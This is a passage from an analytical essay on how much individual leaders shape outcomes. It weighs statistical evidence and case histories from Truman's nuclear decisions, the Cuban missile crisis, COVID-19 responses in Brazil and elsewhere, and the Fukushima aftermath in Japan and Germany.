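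Checking that a result survives different specifications does not solve the problem. In the post's example, people in a large American survey were about 11 percentage points more likely to read their horoscope if they had been randomly given an odd number. This was a coincidence, even though chance would produce so strong a result less than 1% of the time and the estimate hardly changed as more control variables were added. Researchers who study war can test leaders' party, age, sex, education and military service against several measures of conflict, so a few of the links they find are likely to be coincidences too.

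The 39-point estimate for queens is therefore probably too high, and the large effects of age and of electing a challenger may be too. But the total influence of leaders may be larger than any one of these comparisons implies, because two right-wing presidents of the same age can differ greatly in how they judge a threat, and comparing right with left or old with young misses those differences. None of these studies estimates the typical gap between one leader and the next for war, as the study of natural deaths did for growth.

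The data are consistent with a realistic choice between two candidates halving or doubling the risk of war, but also with a much smaller effect. Even if the choice doubled the yearly risk from 2% to 4%, it would lead to one extra war in about every 14 four-year terms and make no visible difference in the other 13.

Counting wars also ignores their size. The two world wars killed more soldiers than all the other wars between states in the past two centuries combined. A leader who slightly raised the chance of minor clashes but avoided one great war would look bad in these data, even though they had done far more good than harm. Wars that large are too rare for any sample of close elections or assassination attempts to measure leaders' effects on them, so the available evidence is the record of what particular leaders decided, what their advisers recommended and who else might have been in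 charge.

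## What did individual leaders change in decisions about nuclear weapons?

Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, three months before the United States tested the first atomic bomb. His health had been failing, but the exact date of his death was a matter of chance, as it was for the leaders in the growth studies who died in office. Harry Truman, who had been vice-president for 82 days, took over a weapons programme he knew almost nothing about.

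If Roosevelt had died twelve weeks earlier, his successor would have been Henry Wallace, who was vice-president until 20 January. Wallace had known about the atomic project since 1941 and was more hopeful than Truman about working with the Soviet Union. One death can't show how much leaders matter on average. But the officials involved left diaries, memos and orders that show who decided what, and Roosevelt and Wallace are two realistic alternatives to Truman for Greenstein's person test.

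### What Truman knew about the bomb

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, mentioned the Manhattan Project to Truman soon after Truman took office but did not press him. On 24 April, in his *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), he asked for a talk "as soon as possible on a highly secret matter". The full briefing took place the next day and lasted 45 minutes at most. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, brought a 23-page report, and Truman kept interrupting to complain that he did not like reading papers. In a three-page memo, Stimson warned that the American monopoly would not last and that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation.

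In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the historian Alex Wellerstein discusses these documents and argues that Truman never properly understood the plan. Truman's one real decision about targets before the attack was to support Stimson, who wanted to spare Kyoto. After the two men discussed it on 24 July, Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Wellerstein concludes that Truman mistook the choice between Kyoto and Hiroshima for one between a city and a military base.

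A telegram that Stimson showed Truman that day may also have misled him about the timing. It said that the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready around 6 August and the second around 24 August. It did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein says Truman did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until 8 August, and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki the next day.

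Groves drafted the order to attack, and Stimson approved it on 25 July. According to a note introducing the *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, Truman approved it too. But Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in the interview *Q&A*, that he has seen no evidence from the time that Truman even saw the order, although most historians assume he did. A handwritten note from Truman survives, but Prologue Magazine's *'Release When Ready'* (2005) shows that he was giving permission for a press release about the bombing.

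The evidence that Truman played a small part is stronger than the evidence about what he believed. The short briefing and the missing signature are documented, but a journal entry might reflect what Truman wanted to believe. Wellerstein calls his own reading an interpretation.

### Would another president have used it?

Truman could have forbidden the first use of the atomic bomb, so by the action test it depended on him. But the attack would have gone ahead if he had done nothing. Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference".

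The person test is easier to apply. Roosevelt had spent years and about $2 billion on the bomb, and in September 1944 he and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration". James Byrnes, Truman's rival for the vice-presidency and later his secretary of state, favoured using it. Wallace is harder to judge, but he had supported the project from the start. Any of them would probably have let the plan proceed, so having Truman as president made at most a small difference to the first use of the bomb.

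The historian Peter Kuznick puts more weight on Truman's own responsibility. Leading atomic scientists had warned that a surprise attack could start an uncontrollable arms race, and their warnings reached Truman's closest advisers, if not Truman himself. On 25 July Truman wrote in his diary that the bomb might be the "fire destruction" of biblical prophecy. Given that fear, he could have asked more questions about the plan. But his moral responsibility doesn't show that he changed the outcome, because a leader can be fully responsible for a decision that any likely alternative leader would also have made.

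Stimson changed the plan more clearly than any other individual. Groves said that Kyoto "would have been the first city bombed" without him. Because Stimson was not the head of government, a statistical study of leaders would count his influence on which city was bombed as structure or luck.

### The halt after Nagasaki

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready to drop in about a week. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, replied that nobody was to use it without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Wallace, now secretary of commerce, Truman said that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

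The halt did not save any city, because Japan surrendered on 14 August, before the next bomb would have been ready. But after the halt the military needed the president's order to drop a bomb, whereas before it could drop each one as it became available unless he objected.

Many presidents would likely have paused the atomic attacks as Truman did. Japan had offered that same day to surrender if the emperor could keep his position, and most presidents would want to control the next atomic attack while they considered such an offer. But Groves and several other generals were pushing to use another bomb, and the reason Truman gave his cabinet for the pause was the killing of children rather than diplomacy. Even so, a British telegram in the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) shows him weighing a third atomic attack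 hours before news of the surrender reached him. It is less certain that other presidents would have gone on treating the bomb as a weapon that only they could release.

### Who controls the weapons?

In 1946 Congress gave custody of the bombs to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and allowed the president to transfer them to the armed forces. Congress did not specify who could order their use. In May 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, asked for a ruling and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might decide on their own initiative.

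On 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the secretary of defence, James Forrestal, asked Truman to hand over the entire atomic stockpile to the military. All the Joint Chiefs and service secretaries supported him. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, and that the people who would use the weapons needed to practise with them. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused. In September he tacitly approved a policy paper, NSC-30, that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president.

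Truman's decision to keep nuclear weapons in civilian custody is better evidence of a leader effect than anything he did in 1945. He rejected the united advice of his military during a crisis, and the reasons he gave were his own. But the commissioners agreed with him, and the law already favoured civilian custody. Some form of presidential control was also likely under any president. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* recounts that an air force general guessed in 1946 that the orders would "probably" come from the president.

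Truman's refusal to let the military hold nuclear weapons may have been the most personal part of his policy, but it did not last. He never transferred more than nine complete bombs, which went to Guam starting in 1951. By the time his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, left office in January 1961, the military held about 90% of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons. The two men's decisions are hard to compare directly because newer weapons came as sealed units that were impractical to store in parts, and planners had become more worried about a surprise attack.

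The rule that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons has lasted, even though it rests on directives rather than a statute. Nobody else has a formal veto. Truman kept the decision from the generals, but this also left his successors with very few constraints on using nuclear weapons, so it mattered more who the president was.

### The bomb in Korea

China entered the Korean War in force in November 1950 and drove back the American-led army. At a press conference on 30 November, transcribed by the Truman Library (1950), Truman said there had "always been active consideration" of using the atomic bomb. He called it a terrible weapon that he did not want to use, but said the commander in the field would have charge of it. Later that day the White House issued a correction saying that only the president could authorise the bomb's use and that he had not done so.

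The refusal easily passes the action test, because the decision was now Truman's and one order would have changed the outcome. Wellerstein considers Truman's revulsion a major reason why nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki. *US Entry into the Korean War* (Matray, 2021) stresses his wish to avoid another world war, a motive almost any president would have shared. Allies were alarmed too, and British prime minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington within days of the press conference. Many American planners also wanted to save their limited supply of bombs for a possible war in Europe.

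Eisenhower, the next president, was readier to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons. He discussed using them in Korea in 1953 but did not do so before the armistice that July. Two presidents with very different attitudes made the same choice, which suggests that circumstances mattered a lot. But the comparison is imperfect, because Truman had faced a rout and Eisenhower inherited a stalemate. The realistic alternative to Truman in 1950 was Thomas Dewey, the Republican he had narrowly beaten in 1948, and nobody knows what Dewey would have done. Truman's attitude probably made atomic war in Korea less likely, but we can't say by how much.

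### Kennedy, Khrushchev and the missiles in Cuba

On 16 October 1962, John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He secretly recorded many of the meetings that followed, so historians can compare what he wanted with what his advisers wanted.

On 16 October 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured an air strike. The Joint Chiefs wanted a large air attack and preparations for an invasion. Over the following days the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and others argued for a naval blockade, which would leave time to negotiate. Kennedy came to agree and announced the blockade on 22 October. If the news had leaked on the 16th and forced him to act at once, he might well have ordered an air strike. The blockade therefore depended on those six days of secrecy as well as on Kennedy.

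An attack on Cuba would have been more dangerous than anyone in Washington knew. The Soviet Union had more than 40,000 troops there, about four times the American estimate, and they had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invading army.

Kennedy differed most from his advisers on 27 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had first offered in a private letter to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. Now he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. Most of the advisers opposed the trade because it would look like betraying an ally. Kennedy kept returning to it. He said that most people would think it fair and that a war to avoid it would be hard to justify. That evening his brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months,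 as long as Moscow kept the promise secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

The views of Kennedy's advisers are rare evidence of what other people wanted when they had the same information as the president at the same time. Their first reactions suggest that several of them would have run a greater risk of war in his place. But recommending an attack is easier than ordering one, and the few advisers Kennedy told about the private assurance accepted it. His vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, might also have become more cautious if the decision had been his.

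Khrushchev's part was at least as large. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles and had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, which any Soviet leader would have seen as reasons to act. But secretly deploying missiles in Cuba was his own idea, and his colleague Anastas Mikoyan had doubted it would work. Khrushchev then ended the crisis without consulting Fidel Castro, who had urged him to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Crediting him for the retreat without counting the risky deployment that made it necessary would badly overstate the good he did.

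Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled everything that happened on 27 October 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain considered firing it and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy had no say in what happened on the submarine, but he did decide how to respond to the loss of the U-2 over Cuba. He and his advisers had earlier agreed to bomb any anti-aircraft site that shot down a plane, but he chose to wait.

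### Former rebels and the pursuit of the bomb

These cases all come from two countries that already had nuclear weapons or were about to. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) looked more broadly at what kind of leader tries to acquire them. They studied 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000 and found that former rebels were much more likely to try. They counted as a rebel anyone who had tried to overthrow a government before taking office, peacefully or not, which includes Mao, Nehru and Charles de Gaulle. They argue that former rebels value national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and accept more risk.

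With other factors held constant, a former rebel has an estimated chance of nearly 25% of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4% for other leaders. These estimates apply when pursuit is most likely, because the calculation sets the number of years a leader has gone without a programme to zero. The raw figures are much lower. In the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing nuclear weapons in 8.4% of their years in office, and other leaders in 2.2% of theirs.

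As with the link between former rebels and war, the cause could be the country's situation rather than its leader. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore controlled for civil war, the political system, the number of neighbouring countries and whether the leader had seized power. They also compared leaders of the same country with each other, a more demanding test that removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, and the link remained. But this test can use only countries that pursued the bomb at some point, which left 621 of 6,949 observations, and it can't rule out the effect of threats that changed over time. For example, founding leaders are often former rebels, and a new state may be at its least secure while they govern.

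The 1,322 leaders are also not all independent cases. Only 41 of them, in 16 countries, pursued nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz class 29 of the 41 as former rebels, and 14 of those governed France or Yugoslavia. France had seven leaders between 1954 and 1959, all classed as former rebels, and its nuclear programme continued under every one. This looks more like one programme with its own momentum than seven separate decisions. But the overall result holds when France and Yugoslavia are excluded. A former rebel also led 13 of the 16 countries in their first recorded year of pursuit. The exceptions were the United States, Britain and Pakistan.

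Fuhrmann and Horowitz also use their model to estimate the chance that West Germany, which never built a bomb, would have had a nuclear weapons programme in 1974. They put the chance at 28% under Helmut Schmidt, and 76% if a former rebel had been in his place. The record of Schmidt's predecessor, Willy Brandt, is a reason to doubt the second figure. Brandt had worked against the Nazi government from exile and might count as a rebel under such a broad definition, yet his government signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

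Other researchers have also linked leaders' backgrounds to their decisions about nuclear weapons. Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024), in *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, report that leaders who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, while leaders who had studied anywhere in the West were less likely to. They suggest that students in nuclear powers learn how the bomb raises a country's standing, while those elsewhere in the West absorb a stronger taboo against it. That is possible, but the first group is part of the second, and there have been so few weapons programmes that a handful of leaders could produce both results. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found that few of the factors used in this kind of research explain the spread of nuclear weapons well, and even fewer help to predict it.

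The finding about former rebels is more convincing than most because it held up in so many checks, but it doesn't predict well what any one leader will do. Countries pursued nuclear weapons in fewer than one in ten of the years they were led by former rebels.

### What single cases can show

The case histories suggest that Truman's influence varied greatly from one decision to the next. It was slight when he let the plan for Hiroshima go ahead, and considerable when he refused to give the generals the stockpile three years later. An average would hide this variation because it assigns each leader one background and one overall effect. Records of meetings can also show which options people considered, who argued against them and when a leader changed his mind. They show, for example, that Kennedy began by favouring an air strike, which a study of 1,322 leaders could not have revealed.

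Without a comparison group, though, conclusions about a leader's effect depend on how plausible the imagined alternative is, and it is most plausible when it changes little. Replacing Kennedy with Johnson on 15 October 1962 leaves the missiles, the advisers and Khrushchev as they were. If Richard Nixon had won in 1960, he might have handled the 1961 invasion of Cuba differently, and Khrushchev might never have sent the missiles. An earlier change therefore tells us less about how another leader would have handled the same crisis.

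Hindsight usually makes leaders look more important than they were. Wellerstein suspects that historians have often filled gaps in the records of 1945 with what makes sense in retrospect, such as a president who carefully studied the order to attack. Leaders encourage this. In notes for a speech in December 1945, Truman wrote that he had made "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" at Potsdam, though no record shows him deciding there whether to use the bomb. Groves had done nothing to bring about the halt after Nagasaki, but he later tried to take credit for it. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the missile crisis, published after his death, made his brother look firmer than he had been. Its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had removed the account of the explicit deal over Turkey.

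The choice of cases adds to the exaggeration, because a crisis in which the leader approved what everyone recommended is less interesting to write about. Suppose the choice of leader matters in 10 out of 100 crises, and historians write about all 10 and only 10 of the other 90. A reader of their books would conclude that leaders matter in half of all crises rather than a tenth.

Knowing how a crisis ended can also hide a leader's effect on the risk. Suppose the risk of nuclear war in October 1962 was 10% under Kennedy and would have been 30% under another president. That president would have tripled the risk of a catastrophe that could have killed many millions of people. But there would still have been a 70% chance of avoiding nuclear war, and historians would then have credited that president's judgement for the peaceful outcome.

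## What did leaders change in the COVID-19 pandemic and after the Fukushima accident?

Researchers could compare how leaders around the world handled the same shock during the pandemic. In Brazil, they could also compare thousands of towns with different mayors and different opinions of the president they shared.

### Bolsonaro's speeches

Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed the danger while state governors were closing schools and shops. On 15 March 2020 he joined a street demonstration, where he took selfies and bumped fists with supporters. On 24 March he gave an address that every television and radio station had to broadcast. He called for a return to normality and said that, with his history as an athlete, the disease would be just a "little flu" for him.

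Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2021), in *More than Words*, tested whether people stayed at home less after these two events. For each of 3,975 municipalities, they used location data from about 60 million phones to calculate the share that stayed within 450 metres of home each day. The average share rose from 25% in February to 53% in the first two weeks of April.

They classed a municipality as pro-government if Bolsonaro's share of the first-round vote in 2018 was above the median for its state. Governors set most of the distancing rules, and those who opposed Bolsonaro might have tightened theirs in response to him. Dividing each state's municipalities in two meant that both groups were mostly under the same rules.

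Before the two events, distancing changed similarly in pro-government places and elsewhere. In the ten days afterwards, it was 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points lower in pro-government places relative to the others. Bolsonaro's other official addresses, in which he did not attack distancing, had no such effect. In-person card spending also rose in pro-government places while online spending did not, so people were probably going out to shop, not only to exercise.

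The change looks small partly because Bolsonaro's vote share was only 14 points higher in the pro-government group of towns than in the other group. Each extra point of vote share went with about 0.08 points less distancing. If that pattern held from 0% to 100%, a town where everyone had voted for him would have had about 8 points less distancing than a town where nobody had.

The study does not establish how much distancing fell in Brazil as a whole. Ajzenman and colleagues point out that some of the gap may come from Bolsonaro's opponents staying at home more. Bolsonaro won 46% of the vote in the first round, so if only his supporters reacted, distancing fell nationally by about 46 × 0.08, or 3.7 points. If his opponents reacted just as strongly in the opposite direction, the national change was close to zero.

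The effect on infections is even less certain. In a simulation, an event like the one on 15 March led to 9% more new infections nationwide after ten days, but this assumes that opponents did not react. Reported cases rose more in pro-government places about six days after the events, but tests were scarce and 95% of the daily figures for municipalities were zero.

Bolsonaro's speeches easily pass Greenstein's person test. Fernando Haddad, the runner-up in 2018, would very likely not have urged Brazilians to go out, and Bolsonaro was contradicting his own health minister. His influence also extended beyond the legal powers of his office. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could not unilaterally overturn local measures against the virus, but the court could not limit what his supporters did out of trust in him. That influence is closer to Weber's charismatic authority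 than to legal authority.

### Women and men as mayors

The same ruling left Brazil's mayors free to impose their own measures. In *Under pressure*, Bruce, Cavgias and colleagues (2021) compared municipalities where a woman narrowly beat a man in the 2016 mayoral election with those where a man narrowly beat a woman. Voters in 2016 could not have chosen a mayor with the pandemic in mind, which removes one form of the selection problem. The main estimates use about 500 municipalities with margins under roughly nine percentage points.

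The table shows the estimated effect of electing a woman on deaths and hospital admissions in 2020, per 100,000 people.

| Outcome | Effect of electing a woman | 95% range | Effect as a share of the average under male mayors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | −25.5 | −41.2 to −9.9 | −44% |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | −47.0 | −84.7 to −9.2 | −30% |
| Deaths from all severe respiratory infections | −19.9 | −38.1 to −1.7 | −25% |
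| Admissions for all severe respiratory infections | −48.1 | −101.7 to +5.6 | −18% |

The last two rows include COVID-19 but do not depend on a positive test, so they help check whether the results reflect some mayors testing less than others. Before the pandemic, deaths and admissions from these infections were similar under female and male mayors. Bruce and colleagues attribute the difference during the pandemic to the rules mayors set. Female mayors were 8 percentage points more likely to require masks and 5.5 points more likely to ban gatherings, but they did not spend more on health or add more hospital beds.

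The estimates are probably too large. Women adopted only about 10% more measures than men, and it is hard to see how that could prevent 44% of deaths. The estimated reduction in COVID-19 deaths ranges from 17% to 70%, and studies this imprecise tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, as in the research on war. Deaths from all severe respiratory infections also fell by less than COVID-19 deaths alone, which implies about six more deaths per 100,000 from other or undiagnosed infections in towns run by women. That may be chance, but it could also mean that those towns attributed fewer deaths to COVID-19. The reduction of 20 deaths from all severe respiratory infections is therefore the safer figure.

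Chauvin and Tricaud (2024), in *Gender and Electoral Incentives*, also studied close Brazilian elections. They found more deaths under female mayors than under male mayors at the start of the pandemic but fewer later in 2020, and they connect this pattern with the approach of new elections.

Bruce and colleagues found that electing a woman reduced COVID-19 deaths mainly where Bolsonaro was popular. In municipalities where his share of the 2018 vote was above the median, having a female mayor reduced deaths by 42 per 100,000. In the rest, the difference between municipalities with female and male mayors was not statistically significant. One explanation is that a careful mayor mattered most where residents were least likely to take precautions on their own initiative. But a significant result in one half of the data and an insignificant one in the other does not prove that the effects differ,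 especially with so few municipalities in each half.

### From mayors to national leaders

Extrapolating to the whole country, Bruce and colleagues estimate that Brazil would have had 14% fewer COVID-19 deaths, or about 75,000 fewer, if women had run half of its municipalities. But the study left out state capitals and cities of more than 200,000 people, and the mayor of São Paulo faces different problems from the mayor of a small town. Bruce and colleagues also caution that their results come from close races and need further support before anyone applies them to female leaders in general.

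Applying them to presidents and prime ministers is harder still. A national leader's decisions could matter much more than a mayor's, because a mayor can require masks in shops but cannot close the border, order vaccines or pay the wages of people told to stay at home. But a national leader also has a health ministry, scientific advisers and a cabinet, which may push different leaders towards the same decision, while the mayor of a small town may decide almost alone. Women who become prime minister have also come through a different selection process from women who become mayor, and may differ less from their male rivals.

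The importance of mayors also varies between countries. Brazilian mayors manage about a fifth of the public health system's resources, whereas Berry and Fowler found no sign that American mayors affect incomes, jobs or crime.

*Pandemic Performance* (Aldrich and Lotito, 2020) compared when national governments issued stay-at-home orders, closed schools and began coordinated information campaigns. It found no statistical evidence that the timing differed in countries led by women. Few countries had a female leader in 2020, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to expect one as large as the one between female and male mayors in Brazil.

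### Populist governments and excess deaths

Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues (2021), in *Populism and COVID-19*, compared populist and other governments in 42 countries during 2020. They counted 11 as populist, including those of Brazil, India, Mexico, Poland, Britain and the United States. To avoid relying on each country's COVID-19 tests, they measured excess mortality, the percentage by which deaths from all causes exceed the number expected from previous years.

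Excess mortality averaged 17.6% under populist governments and 8.2% under others. The gap narrows from 9.4 to 8.1 percentage points after allowing for the week and the region of the world, and to 7.4 after allowing for national income, health spending, the age of the population and many other factors.

This is much weaker evidence than the Brazilian studies provide, because distrust of officials, weak public services or deep divisions could both bring populists to power and raise deaths under any leader. Comparing each country with itself over time would have removed lasting differences between countries, but only Slovakia changed between populist and non-populist government during 2020. Bayerlein and colleagues say that they have found a correlation and have not identified a cause.

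The study's 2,045 weekly observations come from only 40 countries with usable data on deaths, ten of which had populist governments. Turkey's figures cover only Istanbul. Weeks in the same country are not independent, and allowing for this doubles the margin of error, giving a 95% range of about 3 to 13 points.

The proposed explanation, that populist governments did less against the virus, is more doubtful than the gap itself. On the standard index of pandemic measures, populist governments scored higher than the others. They scored lower only after Bayerlein and colleagues subtracted a measure of how far each government had violated democratic standards during the pandemic. Some governments did use the emergency to gain power, but a curfew can be both undemocratic and effective against a virus. People's movements also hardly differed between the two groups until the researchers multiplied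 them by the share of tests that were positive. That share rises when an epidemic is bad, so it would predict deaths even if movement had no effect.

"Populist" also covers leaders who behaved very differently. An analysis published by LSE, a London university, separated populists who downplayed the virus, such as Bolsonaro and Mexico's Andrés Manuel López Obrador, from those who took it seriously. It found that populism did not have the expected relationship with deaths. The label also cannot explain why results changed under the same leader. The Czech government under Andrej Babiš required masks early and had few deaths in spring 2020, then loosened its rules and had one of Europe's worst autumns.

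The pandemic evidence is therefore strongest on narrow questions. A president's words probably changed how some of his supporters behaved, and the choice of mayor probably changed how many people died in some Brazilian towns. Nobody has a comparably good estimate of how many deaths depended on who led a country.

### Kan and the nuclear accident

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. The plant's vulnerability depended largely on the height of its sea defences and the position of its backup generators. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its regulators had settled both long before the accident. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, well above the level of the plant, but the company did not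 strengthen its defences in time.

The prime minister, Naoto Kan, had a degree in applied physics and a long-standing distrust of officials. As health minister in the 1990s, he had exposed his ministry's part in a scandal over blood products contaminated with HIV. During the accident he involved himself in technical details, even asking about the size and weight of the batteries the plant needed. Early on 12 March he flew by helicopter to the plant, where he spent about an hour and pressed its manager, Masao Yoshida, to release steam from reactor 1 so that its containment would not fail. Yoshida's staff were already trying to do this without power and in dangerous radiation.

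That evening Kan asked whether pumping seawater into the reactor could restart a nuclear chain reaction. He did not know that the pumping had begun. A TEPCO executive at his office took the question as a reason to wait and telephoned Yoshida to tell him to stop. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept pumping, so Kan's question had no effect on the reactor, though it could have made the accident worse if Yoshida had stopped.

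The main dispute is about the early hours of 15 March, when workers were losing control of reactor 2. TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, had telephoned ministers to ask about moving staff out, and they understood him to mean everyone. Kan summoned Shimizu, who told him that TEPCO was not planning a complete withdrawal. At about 5.30 a.m. Kan still went to TEPCO's headquarters, told its executives that abandoning the plant was out of the question and set up a joint government and company command there. Soon afterwards, following a loud noise and signs of damage at the plant, about 650 workers left for another nuclear plant nearby and roughly 70 stayed.

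### Two verdicts on Kan

Japan's parliament set up a commission under the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed it mainly on collusion between the industry, its regulators and successive governments. It also criticised Kan, saying that his visit and his office's direct calls to the plant had confused the chain of command and taken up the time of people who were trying to control the reactors. It criticised the delay in declaring an emergency and the piecemeal evacuation orders. The commission concluded that TEPCO had never decided on a full withdrawal, so Kan could not have prevented one, and attributed the misunderstanding to Shimizu's vague language and the government's distrust of the company.

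A private foundation led by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi organised a separate investigation, which reported in February 2012. Its investigators also found Kan's crisis management poor in many ways and thought his interference in technical matters had added to the confusion. But they did not accept TEPCO's denial that it had wanted to pull everyone out of the plant, and they saw Kan's arrival at TEPCO's headquarters as a turning point. Funabashi credited Kan with saving the country from something much worse.

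The parliamentary commission's account of the withdrawal deserves more weight. The commission had legal powers to obtain evidence and questioned TEPCO's leaders, who had declined to speak to the private investigators. In testimony that the government released in 2014, Yoshida also said he had always meant to keep enough people at the plant to run it. Recordings of TEPCO's videoconferences are less clear. They show executives discussing an evacuation to the other plant, but also Shimizu saying nobody had yet made a final decision. With conditions getting worse, a plan to keep a few dozen people at the damaged plant might not have lasted.

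Almost any prime minister would have refused to let TEPCO abandon melting reactors, and two of Kan's ministers had already resisted the idea before he heard of it, so the refusal owed little to Kan personally. His helicopter flight on 12 March was less predictable, as was his decision on 15 March to go to TEPCO's headquarters in person and put government officials inside it. Both actions fit his distrust of what officials and companies told him. That distrust probably did some harm through the flight, but also some good, because the joint command at the headquarters improved the flow of information.

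Later that month, Kan asked the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission to prepare a worst-case scenario. In it, people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres from the plant, including Tokyo. If Kan's visit to TEPCO reduced the risk of that even slightly, it outweighed his mistakes. But if the parliamentary commission is right, the visit may not have reduced that risk at all.

Kan's personal influence is clearer in what he did next. In May 2011 he asked another utility to shut down its Hamaoka plant, which is in an area at high risk of earthquakes. He had no legal power to order this, but the company complied within days. His successor, Yoshihiko Noda, who was from the same party, allowed two reactors at a different plant to restart in 2012. Shinzo Abe, who took office that December, dropped the plan to give up nuclear power.

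### Merkel's reversal

The Fukushima accident changed nuclear policy faster in Germany than in Japan. A German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and it put the agreement into law in 2002. The law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, so the last one would have closed in about 2022. In autumn 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition gave the older reactors another eight years and the newer ones another 14.

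On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day she and the governors of the states with nuclear plants agreed to take the seven oldest reactors off the grid. An eighth was already out of action. Germany's reactor safety commission reported in May that the country's plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. A separate ethics commission, which Merkel had appointed, recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022. (The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.)

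Merkel, who has a doctorate in quantum chemistry, said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risk, because even a country as technically advanced as Japan had failed to control it. She was also under great political pressure. Most Germans already opposed the extension, and tens of thousands had joined a protest against it on 12 March, which activists had planned before the accident. Her party faced an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost 60 years. According to leaked minutes, her economics minister told business leaders that the coming elections explained the suspension. Her party lost power in Baden-Württemberg anyway, and the state got Germany's first Green premier.

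Merkel would have made the same announcement whether she had sincerely changed her mind or was calculating votes, so the timing cannot show which mattered more. But she made the suspension permanent after the state election, which suggests that it was not meant only to influence that election.

### The cost of closing the reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate the effects of the phase-out. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimate that this cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident to believe that the benefits of the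 phase-out exceeded its costs.

The estimate depends on how one values a life. In an earlier version of the study, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that version's figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year. That works out to at least $7.6 million per death. Halving that value would make the total much lower without changing the number of deaths.

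Only part of the cost counts as Merkel's leader effect, because the reactors would eventually have closed under another leader too. For example, an older reactor might have been due to close in 2013 under the 2002 law and in 2021 under the 2010 extension. Closing it in 2011 loses two years of operation compared with the old law but ten compared with the extension, so the cost attributed to the decision is five times as large when the extension is the baseline.

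One realistic alternative to Merkel was Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the Social Democrat she beat in 2009. His party supported the 2002 law, so he would probably have kept it, and most of the older reactors would have closed within a few years of 2011 anyway. Compared with him, Merkel brought some closures forward but hardly changed the final date.

Another Christian Democrat would probably have passed the extension and then faced the same protests and state election. Merkel's coalition partners also turned against nuclear power that spring, and the Christian Social Union, her party's Bavarian ally, pushed for an early end date. Another chancellor from her party would very likely have closed at least some old reactors, but it is less certain that they would have firmly committed to closing all the others by 2022. A more cautious leader might have returned to the flexible limits of the 2002 law,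 or waited for the results of the safety review before deciding.

Other countries' reactions also suggest that domestic politics mattered more than the accident alone. Switzerland decided to phase out nuclear power too, and Italian voters rejected a return to it, but Britain and France kept their plants. Germany had an unusually strong anti-nuclear movement and a large Green party, and its parliament had weakened a phase-out law only months before the accident.

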